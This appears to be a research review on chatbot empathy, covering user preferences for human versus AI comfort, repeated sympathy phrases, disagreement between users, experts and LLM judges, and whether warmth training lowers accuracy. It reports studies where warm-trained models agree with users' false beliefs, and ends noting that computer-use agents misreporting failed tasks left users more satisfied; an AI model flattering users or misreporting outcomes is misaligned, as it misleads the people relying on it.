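If people care who comforts them, it should affect whom they choose. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) tested this in four studies. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these, one from a human and one from an AI.

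| Study | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in rated quality or empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

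In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was modest, and in the first and last studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Other evidence suggests that some people strongly prefer humans. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Study*, participants in the research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

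The paradox may arise because people chose before they had read anything, based on what they expected or wanted, and then rated what they got. If they had merely underestimated the AI, they should have chosen it more often over the 16 or 20 rounds of the first three studies, which the researchers could check. But if they wanted another person to know what had happened to them, a well-written reply from a machine would not have changed their minds. Wenger and colleagues also point out that people avoid AI advice on many subjects, so the preference may have little to do with empathy.

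The ratings may also be biased because people rated only replies from the source they had just chosen. Those who chose AI may already have been receptive to it.

The results on effort partly support Perry's view but also complicate it. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more empathic they thought it was, and in the second and third studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies than for AI ones. But people thought the AI had made more effort than the human writers. Some may have judged the effort as if a human had written the reply, and others may not have considered that writing takes a machine no effort. It was also not hard for the AI to look more diligent than the human writers. Each research assistant in the first study had to write 40 replies to imaginary people, and the gap in perceived effort was much smaller in the third study, which used selected writers.

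Perry may be right that effort is part of what makes empathy valuable. But people seem to judge effort largely from the text, so she may be wrong if she expects them to notice its absence in a chatbot's reply.

### Valuing empathy that nobody feels

*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, published in October 2026, helps explain how people can regard a chatbot's empathy as an imitation and still value it. The researchers interviewed 21 American chatbot users and asked what they meant by "empathy". The answers covered five things: understanding a person, sharing their emotions, caring about them, expressing support and helping.

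Most participants thought that chatbots could not share emotions or care, but could understand, express support and help, and they valued this. Their criteria for understanding were demanding. They credited a chatbot with understanding when it went beyond repeating their words, remembered relevant details, asked a perceptive question or recognised a feeling they had not mentioned. One participant said that a chatbot had worked out the reasons behind their feelings without being told, which "made me feel seen and understood".

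A user can heavily discount a chatbot's care while hardly discounting its understanding, because only care requires a feeling. This distinction fits the label experiments and also explains how people who believe a chatbot has no empathy could still give it a decent score for perceived empathy.

For some users, the chatbot's lack of feeling was even an advantage. One user could tell ChatGPT more because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. But another said they would be less willing to discuss their trauma with a chatbot that seemed too fake or robotic.

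A few participants did find chatbot empathy manipulative, typically after the chatbot had failed at a task. One complained that it "focuses on my emotional reaction" and glossed over the error. This participant objected to receiving sympathy instead of help, which also happened to the stranded airline passengers. A human helpdesk could easily provoke the same complaint.

The interviews can show that some people hold this combination of attitudes, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, which would have excluded anyone who thinks a machine's sympathy is worthless. All 21 participants used chatbots for therapy or companionship.

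### Two chatbots with the same label

The biggest problem with this view is that it cannot explain why users would rate two chatbots differently when they know that both are machines. All four versions in the psychiatric interview experiment were chatbots. If patients lowered their ratings because no human was involved, they would have done so for all four, which would not explain the gap in engagement between the versions with and without empathy instructions.

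Defenders of the view could reply that people discount a machine's claims about feelings, not everything it writes. The version with empathy instructions made more of these claims, so people would discount more of what it wrote. The results from Seitz support this, since the chatbots differed only in such claims. But the interviewing chatbot also made such claims when it had empathy instructions and no topic list, and patients found that version more engaging than the one with both.

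The experiment by Ruben and colleagues gives the reply little support. ChatGPT's texts contained noticeably more validation and reassurance than the doctors' texts, so if readers discounted emotional claims from a machine, the chatbot label should have lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's texts more. It lowered them by 0.35 points, compared with 0.25 for the doctors' texts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, readers of a single medical answer may not have paid much attention to its emotional claims.

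Repetition may also trigger users' distrust of machines. Users know that they are talking to a chatbot but do not think about it constantly, and an "I understand your feelings" that fits the conversation may pass without comment. When the same sentence appears a third time, it may remind them that they are talking to a machine, and they may start to discount everything it says about feelings. In that case better wording would help after all, because it would remind users less often. Seitz similarly suggests that sympathy might seem more authentic if a chatbot expressed it only after recognising an emotion and not by default.

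An experiment could separate these explanations by having a conversation partner write "I understand your feelings" either once or four times, with half of the participants believing the partner is human and half believing it is a chatbot. If people object to a machine claiming to understand feelings, a single use should lower authenticity ratings, but only in the chatbot group. If they object to repetition, four uses should lower ratings more than one in both groups. If repetition matters because it reminds people that they are talking to a machine, the added uses should lower ratings in the chatbot group and have little effect in the other.

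## Whether one reply or a whole conversation is rated, and by whom

Most of the evidence that people like formulaic sympathy comes from raters outside the conversation who read single replies, while most complaints about repetition come from people who were using a chatbot. The two groups may not disagree, since someone who reads only one reply cannot see whether its phrases are repeated in others.

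Outsiders, though, see less of the conversation, and the problem discussed isn't theirs. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, people received a single AI reply about their own situation and still rated it highly, so a personal stake alone doesn't make people rate the formula poorly. If using a chatbot changes people's minds, the cause is more likely to be something that happens after the first reply.

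### Users who rated their own conversations

Suh and colleagues gathered the SENSE-7 ratings from 109 employees of a large technology company, who held 695 conversations over about four weeks. Each employee used one of four chatbots for whatever they needed. About 44% of the conversations were information tasks, 30% were about personal problems and 26% were about problems at work.

After each conversation, workers rated each reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for overall empathy and seven aspects of it: recognising feelings, understanding the user's point of view, responding appropriately, wanting to help, showing interest, considering the user's circumstances and remembering earlier details. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply, and did so for more than half of the replies. Then they rated the whole conversation. Because they rated every reply in hindsight, a bad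 ending could have affected how they rated earlier replies, and the ratings cannot show when a repeated phrase becomes annoying.

In the 672 conversations that the team could anonymise, users' average rating was good or very good in 604 and poor or very poor in only 20. The chatbots ran on the same older models that, according to Zhan and colleagues, reused about half their tactics from one turn to the next. Evidently, users can still find a chatbot empathetic when it repeats itself a good deal.

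Two of the chatbots used the same GPT-4 model, one with a prompt about the seven aspects of empathy and one without. Users rated the version with the prompt 0.35 points higher for empathy, after adjustment for differences in users and tasks. Empathy instructions raised perceived empathy here, as they had in the psychiatric interviews. The prompt described the qualities that users would rate, which must have helped. Users also rated engagement, so the same data could show whether it fell.

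### How much a poor reply matters

Conversations in which the user rated at least one reply poor scored 0.66 points lower for overall empathy, again after adjustment. Suh and colleagues describe this as the effect of even a single poor turn, but the group includes conversations with several poor turns.

Averaging would explain much of the drop. Users rated about 4.6 replies per conversation, so one poor reply in place of a good one would lower the average by about 0.43 points. The rest could come from further poor replies or from users giving bad moments extra weight. Conversations with a poor reply also ran longer (11.7 turns versus 9.5), which gave the chatbot more chances to write one.

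A chatbot that follows a safe formula should rarely write a poor reply, which would protect its rating in a long conversation unless users came to see the fourth "I understand how you feel" as a poor reply. The team does not report how many of the poor replies were repetitive, although the transcripts could show this.

Reply length made no significant difference to empathy ratings, even though the chatbots' average reply lengths ranged from 651 to 1,827 characters. This makes long replies a slightly less likely explanation for the link Zhan and colleagues found between tactic stickiness and unwillingness to return, though a long reply can be tiresome without seeming less empathetic.

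Users who gave higher empathy ratings also tended to say they had succeeded in their task (r = 0.619), felt engaged (0.632), had a positive interaction (0.657) and would use the chatbot again (0.602). Each worker contributed several conversations, so these correlations must partly reflect people who rate everything highly. Task success was also self-reported. Still, perceived empathy and engagement usually increase together among chatbot users, so the split in the psychiatric interviews needs a more specific explanation than a general dislike of chatbot sympathy.

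### What the users complained about

Workers could add comments, and Suh and colleagues focused on those about conversations rated very high or very low. The comments show what some users objected to, but not how common each objection was.

The clearest complaints about repetition concern what the chatbot did, not how it expressed sympathy. One worker wanted a short introductory blurb for an email and got five paragraphs. When asked to check its answer against the instructions, the chatbot sent another five. Someone with a difficult boss wanted to talk about their feelings and disliked that the chatbot kept pushing one solution. Another worker told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming. It apologised and offered three more, and the worker called the empathy "superficial".

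None of the comments quoted in the paper objects to a repeated sentence of sympathy, although the researchers say that many users disliked emotional statements from a chatbot that had not engaged with their problem. The closest example is the chatbot's default answer to people in distress, which said it was "really sorry" but unable to help. A worker who received it after describing the guilt of suing their own sister complained that a cry for help had met with "I can't help you". The worker would probably have disliked a newly worded refusal just as much.

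Some users liked the formula. One praised a reply that opened with "I can definitely understand why you're feeling anxious about this situation" before giving advice, the same order as in the template Gueorguieva and colleagues found. The worker with the difficult boss marked the chatbot down for "jumping to solutions right away", without such an opening.

Users also minded when the chatbot forgot things. It got one of the lowest average ratings for remembering earlier details (3.83, against 4.13 for responding appropriately), and people complained about having to repeat themselves. "I understand your feelings" requires no memory of the conversation, so a chatbot that relies on it misses an easy way to show that it has kept track of what the user said.

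### Chatbots compared with human partners

In the study by Liu and colleagues, paid online workers read a news article and then discussed it by text with a person or a chatbot. The researchers analysed 155 conversations, 96 of them with chatbots. The chatbots were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person and to write no more than two sentences at a time.

Users rated the chatbots 4.04 out of 7 for genuine empathy and the human partners 5.42. On a scale from 0 to 4, the gap was wider for sharing the user's emotions (1.62 against 2.37) than for seeing the user's point of view (2.33 against 2.66). Outside readers usually rate chatbots above humans, but the users' being part of the conversation is only one possible reason for the difference. The chatbots' messages began with "Bot:", so users knew they were talking to a chatbot, while most outside readers don't know which replies came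 from one. The users were also discussing the news and had not asked for comfort.

The finding that chatbots scored higher for conversation quality comes from statistical models that compare partners with the same level of perceived empathy, so it doesn't show that chatbots had a higher average score. Their advantage shrank as perceived empathy rose, which means that seeming unempathetic lowered the conversation's rating less when the partner was a chatbot.

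Users in the study rated their partner once, at the end of the conversation, and none of the analyses compares early turns with late ones. The study therefore has no result showing that perceived empathy declines during a conversation, though it has been cited as evidence that it does.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, come closer to showing a decline. They had a language model play users with troubling moral attitudes and used mainly LLM judges to assess other chatbots' replies. Some replies were shallow or repetitive, and failures became more common as the conversations grew more heated. But the simulated users were told to become more confrontational at each stage, so later turns were harder than early ones. No real users took part, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have felt less understood.

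Liu and colleagues also ran automatic scorers over their conversations, including three from the research behind EPITOME that used a scale from 0 to 2. The chatbots' messages scored higher than the humans' for emotional warmth (0.52 against 0.32) but much lower for interpreting what the user was going through (0.07 against 0.31). Scores for attempts to explore the user's experiences did not differ significantly. The warmth and interpretation scores suggest that chatbots sound warm without showing understanding, but a scorer of the same kind did badly when another team compared it with users' judgments.

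### An algorithm that missed what carers saw

In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025) asked 28 family carers to try four versions of a support chatbot, each for at least eight turns. The carers rated from 0 to 2 how far each version showed warmth, reflected their feelings accurately and helped them explore feelings they hadn't expressed. An algorithm scored the replies for the same three qualities.

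| Average score (0 to 2) | Warmth: carers | Warmth: algorithm | Reflecting feelings: carers | Reflecting feelings: algorithm | Exploring feelings: carers | Exploring feelings: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: problem-solving therapy | 1.57 | 0.81 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.02 |
| Version 2: adds motivational interviewing | 1.79 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| Version 3: adds questions about what led to the problem | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
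| Version 4: like version 3, on a different model | 1.74 | 0.81 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.77 | 0.74 |

The carers thought that every version reflected their feelings well, but the algorithm found almost no sign of this. It was trained on single replies to single posts, mostly written by people. It may therefore fail to detect how a chatbot shows understanding over several turns, in which case the low score for interpretation in the news conversations means little.

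The algorithm and the carers also disagreed about which version was best. The algorithm's published totals seem to be a mistake, since they repeat its warmth scores. Adding its three scores together instead puts version 4 last, with 1.56 out of 6, whereas the carers put it first, with 5.21. But the carers' preferences were too slight to be statistically significant, so this disagreement is weaker evidence against the algorithm than the scores for reflecting feelings.

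The chatbot's developers had criticised an earlier version for expressing empathy in repetitive phrases. Version 1 in this study used the best set-up from that earlier work, yet carers still rated its empathy 4.79 out of 6, not significantly lower than their ratings for the versions meant to improve on it. One complaint about the top-rated version was that it felt "scripted".

That complaint suggests another reason the evidence seems to conflict. Much of the support for the formula comes from average ratings, while much of the criticism comes from comments. A chatbot can get high ratings from nearly everyone and still draw plenty of quotable complaints.

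### Experts and lay readers

Outside raters also disagree with one another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, put 48 mental health questions to eight chatbots. Two psychiatrists rated the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5, and two volunteers without medical training did the same while imagining themselves as users. The psychiatrists rated 109 of the 384 replies 4 or higher, while the volunteers rated 46 that high. For GPT-5.2, the psychiatrists rated seven replies that high and the volunteers rated none.

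In a study by Kumar and colleagues, two lay volunteers gave higher average scores than two psychiatrists on 18 of 21 questions. With so few raters, the difference may reflect individual temperament. The volunteers are also poor stand-ins for users, because they had not asked the questions and saw one reply at a time. But both groups gave their highest ratings to the same two chatbots, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, so a comparison between chatbots can hold even when different raters give different scores.

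In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction* (Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), eight specialists, all in dentistry, agreed only moderately on the empathy of replies to questions about jaw problems. An algorithm trained on the EPITOME data often scored replies as showing no empathy when the specialists had found some, as also happened with the carers' chatbot.

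### The same conversations, rated from inside and outside

The studies so far changed the raters, the text or both. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, kept the text the same. They took 1,920 six-turn conversations in which people had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated it. They paid other people to read the conversations and answer the same questions.

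The readers' ratings of overall quality correlated with the users' at only 0.32. The users' scores showed finer differences between the chatbots than the readers' scores, which clearly set only one chatbot apart from the rest. The users' scores also differed between happy and unhappy situations.

Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that outsiders miss much of what users experience, but a good part of the gap between the two groups' ratings may be noise. Three outsiders rated each conversation, and their agreement on overall quality was only 0.11, little better than chance. Even an average of three such ratings could not be expected to correlate much above 0.5 with anything. Better instructions or more raters would reduce the noise.

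This study comes closest to what is needed to settle the matter, but it leaves the main question open. The readers saw whole conversations, so they had the same chance as users to notice repetition. Both groups rated how repetitive the chatbot was, but the researchers did not vary the repetition at random, and a chatbot that repeats itself may have other faults. The chatbots also predate ChatGPT.

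### When an LLM judge can stand in for people

Kumar and colleagues published their research in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarises it as showing that LLMs judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts, where "better" means closer to the experts. The people who had received the support agreed more with the non-experts.

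LLM judges did best on questions where experts agreed with one another, which were mostly about visible behaviour. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter had encouraged someone to say more. It fell to 0.17 on whether the supporter had dismissed the person's feelings, though agreement among the experts on that question was also only between 0.35 and 0.51. This weakness matters because a stock phrase can easily come across as dismissive.

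When rating the use of paraphrasing to show understanding, the judge agreed with the median of three experts more closely (0.59) than the experts agreed with one another (0.37 to 0.47). This doesn't mean that the judge outdid the experts, because a median is steadier than any single expert's opinion. People wrote the support in all four sets of conversations, so these results can't rule out that a language model might be more forgiving of sympathy written in its own style.

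Three studies compared an LLM judge with people who had used a chatbot:

| Study | Judge | What users had rated | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svikhnushina and Pu | GPT-4 | Overall quality of four early chatbots | 0.58 |
| Suh and colleagues | GPT-4o | Empathy of four chatbots | 0.37 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Empathy of chatbots with one shared prompt | 0.06 |

The judges may not differ as much as these figures suggest. The early chatbots varied a lot in quality, which makes their conversations easier to rank correctly. In SENSE-7, nearly all the ratings were good or very good. The judge chose the correct one of five levels 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "very good". The last study had only 96 chatbot conversations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.26.

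Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-4o's ratings as aligned with those of users. The averages do align, in that both GPT-4o and users gave chatbots lower scores than they gave humans, but GPT-4o's ratings of individual conversations barely tracked how empathetic users had found the chatbot. A developer could use a judge like GPT-4o to compare two very different chatbots, but not to find the conversations in which repeated sympathy had put someone off.

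### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether the rating format explains the disagreement, researchers would need to have the same replies rated both ways and control the repetition themselves. They could randomly assign users to a chatbot that opens every reply with the same empathy phrase, one that opens each reply with a different empathy phrase, or one that uses no such phrase. The software would add the phrase after the model had written the rest of the reply and hide it from the model in later turns, so that it could not influence the advice. Everyone, including the outside readers, would know that a chatbot had written the replies.

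Users would rate perceived understanding, perceived authenticity and engagement at the end of the conversation. Half would also rate each reply as it arrived, which would show when their opinion changed. The other half would not, because being asked about empathy after every reply might draw attention to the repeated phrase. One group of outsiders would rate single replies, each shown with the message it answered, and another would rate whole conversations.

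If repetition makes a chatbot seem not to understand, users and people who read whole conversations should rate the version that repeats one phrase below the version that varies its phrases, but people who read single replies should not. If people simply like empathy phrases, every group should rate both versions above the plain one. If people distrust a machine's claims about feelings, they should rate both versions as less authentic than the plain one, even when they see only one reply. If only the users rate the repeated phrase lower, being the person addressed must affect the rating.

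Detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation would take about 140 users for each version, ten times the number in the whole psychiatric interview experiment. Recording who comes back would also help, since people may not be able to report what affects them. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, users struggled to tell the versions of the coaching chatbot apart, but fewer dropped out if they had started with the most empathetic one. With so few users, this could easily be chance.

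An easier first step would use existing conversations. The SENSE-7 transcripts include users' ratings of each reply, so researchers could ask outsiders to rate the same replies, shown one at a time, and compare the scores. If users tire of repetition, their ratings should start close to the outsiders' and fall further below them as the conversation goes on. A widening gap would not prove that repetition was the cause, because later replies differ from early ones in other ways. But if the gap stayed the same, the large experiment would be much harder to justify.

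## Whether showing empathy costs a chatbot its task

The explanations so far are that people hear the sympathy too often or do not believe a machine can mean it. Another possibility is that they dislike only its effect on the rest of the conversation. If a chatbot uses half of each message to comfort someone, its questions come later and its advice gets shorter. Users might complain about the repeated "I understand how you feel" only because it is the easiest part to notice, in which case rewording it would change little.

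Showing empathy could interfere with a chatbot's task in several ways. An instruction to be empathetic might make the model neglect its other instructions. Sympathetic sentences might take up space needed for a question or an answer. Training a model to sound warm might also change what it tells people.

### Competing instructions

Chen and colleagues suspected that their longest prompt was too demanding for the model. Newer models also comply less reliably when given more instructions. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three of them between one and 20 instructions at a time, such as including at least three bullet points or avoiding the word "however", and used software to check which instructions the replies followed. With one instruction, each model complied about 96% of the time. With five, compliance was between 82% and 85%. With 20, it was 60% for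 Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the random combinations included contradictory instructions, such as to write at most 50 words and at least 150. But about 12% of the pairs that a model could have satisfied together still failed more often than their separate success rates would predict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) also found that conflict between instructions helps explain why compliance falls as developers add more of them. An instruction to comfort people could plausibly conflict with one to ask a single short question.

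These tests are only indirect evidence about empathy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests up to 160 simultaneous rules, but these cover things like word counts and a required first word. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit in its own tests, which cover keywords, character counts and formatting. Empathy is a matter of degree, unlike whether a model uses a required word.

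Closer evidence comes from *MathBuddy*, in which Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) told a small model acting as a maths tutor what emotion the student was showing. The share of the tutor's replies that a scoring model rated above the reference replies then fell from 28% to 21% under a simple prompt and from 33% to 12% under a longer one. The bigger drop under the longer prompt would be expected if instructions compete with each other. But the rates rose to 37% and 35% when the team added another instruction, to motivate bored students and challenge engaged ones. The information about emotion seems to have done harm mainly when the model wasn't told how to use it.

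The psychiatric interviews do not fit a simple overload explanation either, because the version without empathy instructions had fewer instructions but broke the one-question rule more often.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a short prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy. All eight became less likely to go along with users' mistaken views (sycophancy), but seven also failed more often to validate users' feelings when they should have. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of four models.

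### Sympathy that takes up the turn

If a chatbot's messages stay the same length, adding sympathy leaves less room for other content. In the psychiatric experiment, the interviewing chatbots wrote messages of almost equal length with and without empathy instructions, and the version with the instructions covered slightly fewer topics.

A limit on the number of turns should make this problem worse. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models interview simulated patients for at most ten rounds. GPT-5 made every diagnosis from the interviews, so an interviewer's own medical knowledge could not make up for poor questions. An LLM judge scored the interviewers' empathy.

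Among the four leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest empathy score (0.77 out of 1) and also obtained the most relevant information, 38.5% of the total. GPT-5-Chat had the lowest empathy score (0.46) and obtained 30.2%. Diagnostic accuracy varied little, from 66.2% for Claude to 69.2% for GPT-4o. The comparison is between different models, so Claude may simply have been better at both sympathising and asking questions. Still, its result shows that a strict limit on turns does not force a chatbot to choose between them.

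Sympathy can also draw out information. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians interviewed a simulated patient, and 9% of their messages contained no question, whereas every message from a language model contained one. One clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient disclosed more in reply than they had to the previous question. This is only one remark to a simulated patient, but it suggests that whether sympathy hinders the task depends on the kind of sympathy, because a remark about someone's own situation gives them something to add to or correct, while "I understand your feelings" does not.

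At worst, sympathy replaces the answer. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added emotional remarks to medical questions in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, the accuracy of a small Llama model fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering, even though it had not been told to be empathetic.

### Training a model to be warm

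The way developers train a chatbot can make its answers worse, even when it has plenty of space and a short prompt. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend while preserving every factual detail. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

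The original and warm models answered the same questions, which all had verifiable answers. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 points higher on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for model and task, was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably reflects harder conditions.

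Emotional messages widened the gap between the warm and original models, to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. A support chatbot will get messages from sad users more often than most chatbots.

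Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The training might have damaged the models generally. But the warm models did about as well as the originals in tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, which tend to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average gap only slightly, to 6.99 points.
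- Any further training on these conversations might have caused the errors. The team therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above.

The team also put the warmth instructions in the prompts of three models that had not been trained for warmth. This increased errors too, but by less than training did, and not consistently. Shi and colleagues found prompts similarly unpredictable. The same warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia from 73.2% to 62.0%, but raised the small Llama model's accuracy on maths problems from 39.0% to 64.6% while halving it on medical reasoning. The psychiatric interviewer that scored low for engagement had a prompt and no special training, so the results on training may have little bearing on it.

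### Whether warmth or the training did the damage

Shi and colleagues argue that warmth is not the root cause. They rebuilt the training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues had not made: they also trained models on ChatGPT's original replies, with no change of tone. This table gives the results for three of the kinds of question that both teams used:

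| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Llama 8B: original replies | Llama 8B: warm replies | Qwen3 8B: original replies | Qwen3 8B: warm replies | DeepSeek-R1 8B: original replies | DeepSeek-R1 8B: warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

On average, models lost 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so tone made almost no difference overall for these models.

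This seems to contradict the cold-style comparison, in which training on the same conversations did little harm, but the cold-style models were much larger and trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Training on short, direct replies may also help models answer factual questions, which would make cold training look harmless even if training on ordinary replies was harmful. Neither team trained large models on unaltered replies, so it is uncertain how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth.

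Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth does harm performance. They built a second training set from examples that resembled the test questions. Training on warm answers to these examples did little harm to factual accuracy, but it lowered scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. Models trained to use a warm tone only for emotional support, and other tones elsewhere, scored higher than the always-warm models (0.42, 0.51 and 0.62). Constant warmth therefore seems to make a model more likely to contradict its beliefs, even when its factual accuracy holds up. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) similarly found that nine of 13 models became more sycophantic as the characters they played became more agreeable.

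The damage also depends on what else developers reward. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to find and book things such as restaurants and hotels. When they rewarded it only for pleasing simulated users, those users' sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, but task success fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. When they rewarded both sentiment and task success, sentiment rose to 0.352 and task success to 58.0%. With a different underlying model, rewarding sentiment alone raised task success slightly.

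### When ratings and task success rise together

Studies that add empathy to a chatbot seldom measure its task performance independently. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) similarly criticizes efforts to make healthcare text more empathetic for rarely considering the effect on factual accuracy. Some studies report good results on both empathy and task performance, but what those results show depends heavily on who judged the task.

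Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, compared two IT support chatbots, one of which adapted its tone to the user's emotions. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a model to conduct first psychiatric interviews, rewarding it for communication, diagnosis and safety together. The table sets their results beside those of the maths tutor and the booking assistant, with the less emotionally aware or untrained version first:

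| Task | People who used the chatbot | Their ratings | Task success | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT support | 30 friends and relatives | Has the necessary knowledge: 3.44 and 4.36 out of 5 | No significant difference (67% solved overall) | Users |
| Maths tutoring | 30 adults and teenagers | Generally higher satisfaction | No learning gain reported | – |
| Booking | Paid online workers | Sentiment: 4.05 and 4.22 out of 5 | 87.8% and 90.9% | Users |
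| Psychiatric intake | 32 psychiatrists playing patients | Good communication: 65.2% and 82.0% of a checklist | Appropriate range of diagnoses: 33.3% and 68.3% | 15 other psychiatrists |

The IT support study shows that users' reports can be misleading. The researchers had invented the problems, such as Word crashing whenever it opened, so participants had no broken computer on which to try the advice. Two-thirds of them said the chatbot had solved the problem, but they could judge only whether the advice sounded right. Participants also thought the emotion-sensitive chatbot was more knowledgeable, although there is no sign that it gave better advice.

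Kar and colleagues gave students maths tests before and after tutoring, and the scores would have been a proper measure of the task. But they based their claim that empathy helped learning on questionnaires and facial expressions. Positive expressions lasted an average of 1.14 seconds when the tutor responded to emotions and 0.93 seconds when it did not, but a student can smile at a tutor without learning any maths.

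In the booking study, people who used the emotion-aware version reported slightly more success, but each version had fewer than 100 ratings, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When software checked the same assistant's work with simulated users, it had completed only 58.0% of tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with the success real users reported, because the simulated users wrote differently and the software could misread replies. But real users reported only whether they had received all the information they asked for, and may not have noticed when it was wrong.

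The psychiatric study is the best evidence that communication and diagnosis can improve together, because separate psychiatrists judged the diagnoses without knowing which version had conducted the interview. The people playing patients also saw more care and commitment from the trained version. However, the training changed far more than empathy, so the study can't show that empathy improved the diagnoses. The trained version also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with eight for the untrained one. With no limit on turns, it could express any amount of sympathy and still ask its questions, which a chatbot on a ten-minute call could not do.

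### Why a chatbot can seem more expert than it is

Users can't judge most of this well. They can see whether a chatbot is polite, fluent and relevant to what they just said. But *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that people without medical training have few ways to check a recommendation independently, and they have even fewer ways to notice a missing question. A doctor might ask the woman whose father wanders at night whether his confusion got worse suddenly, since an infection can cause that. If a chatbot never asks, she has no reason to think it missed anything.

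Omissions are also the more common fault in some kinds of medical information. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI-generated summaries against doctors' criteria and found that 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Even the trained psychiatric interviewer left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews. Schmidgall and colleagues note that a safety filter scanning a chatbot's messages for harmful text cannot detect when the chatbot has failed to ask a question.

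More complete answers can even be less appealing. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them as more accurate and complete. However, they trusted Gemini's answers more when doctors rated them as more accurate.

Users may also be satisfied because a chatbot misled them about the result. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer for someone, users tended to be more satisfied with some failed tasks when the agent misreported the outcome.

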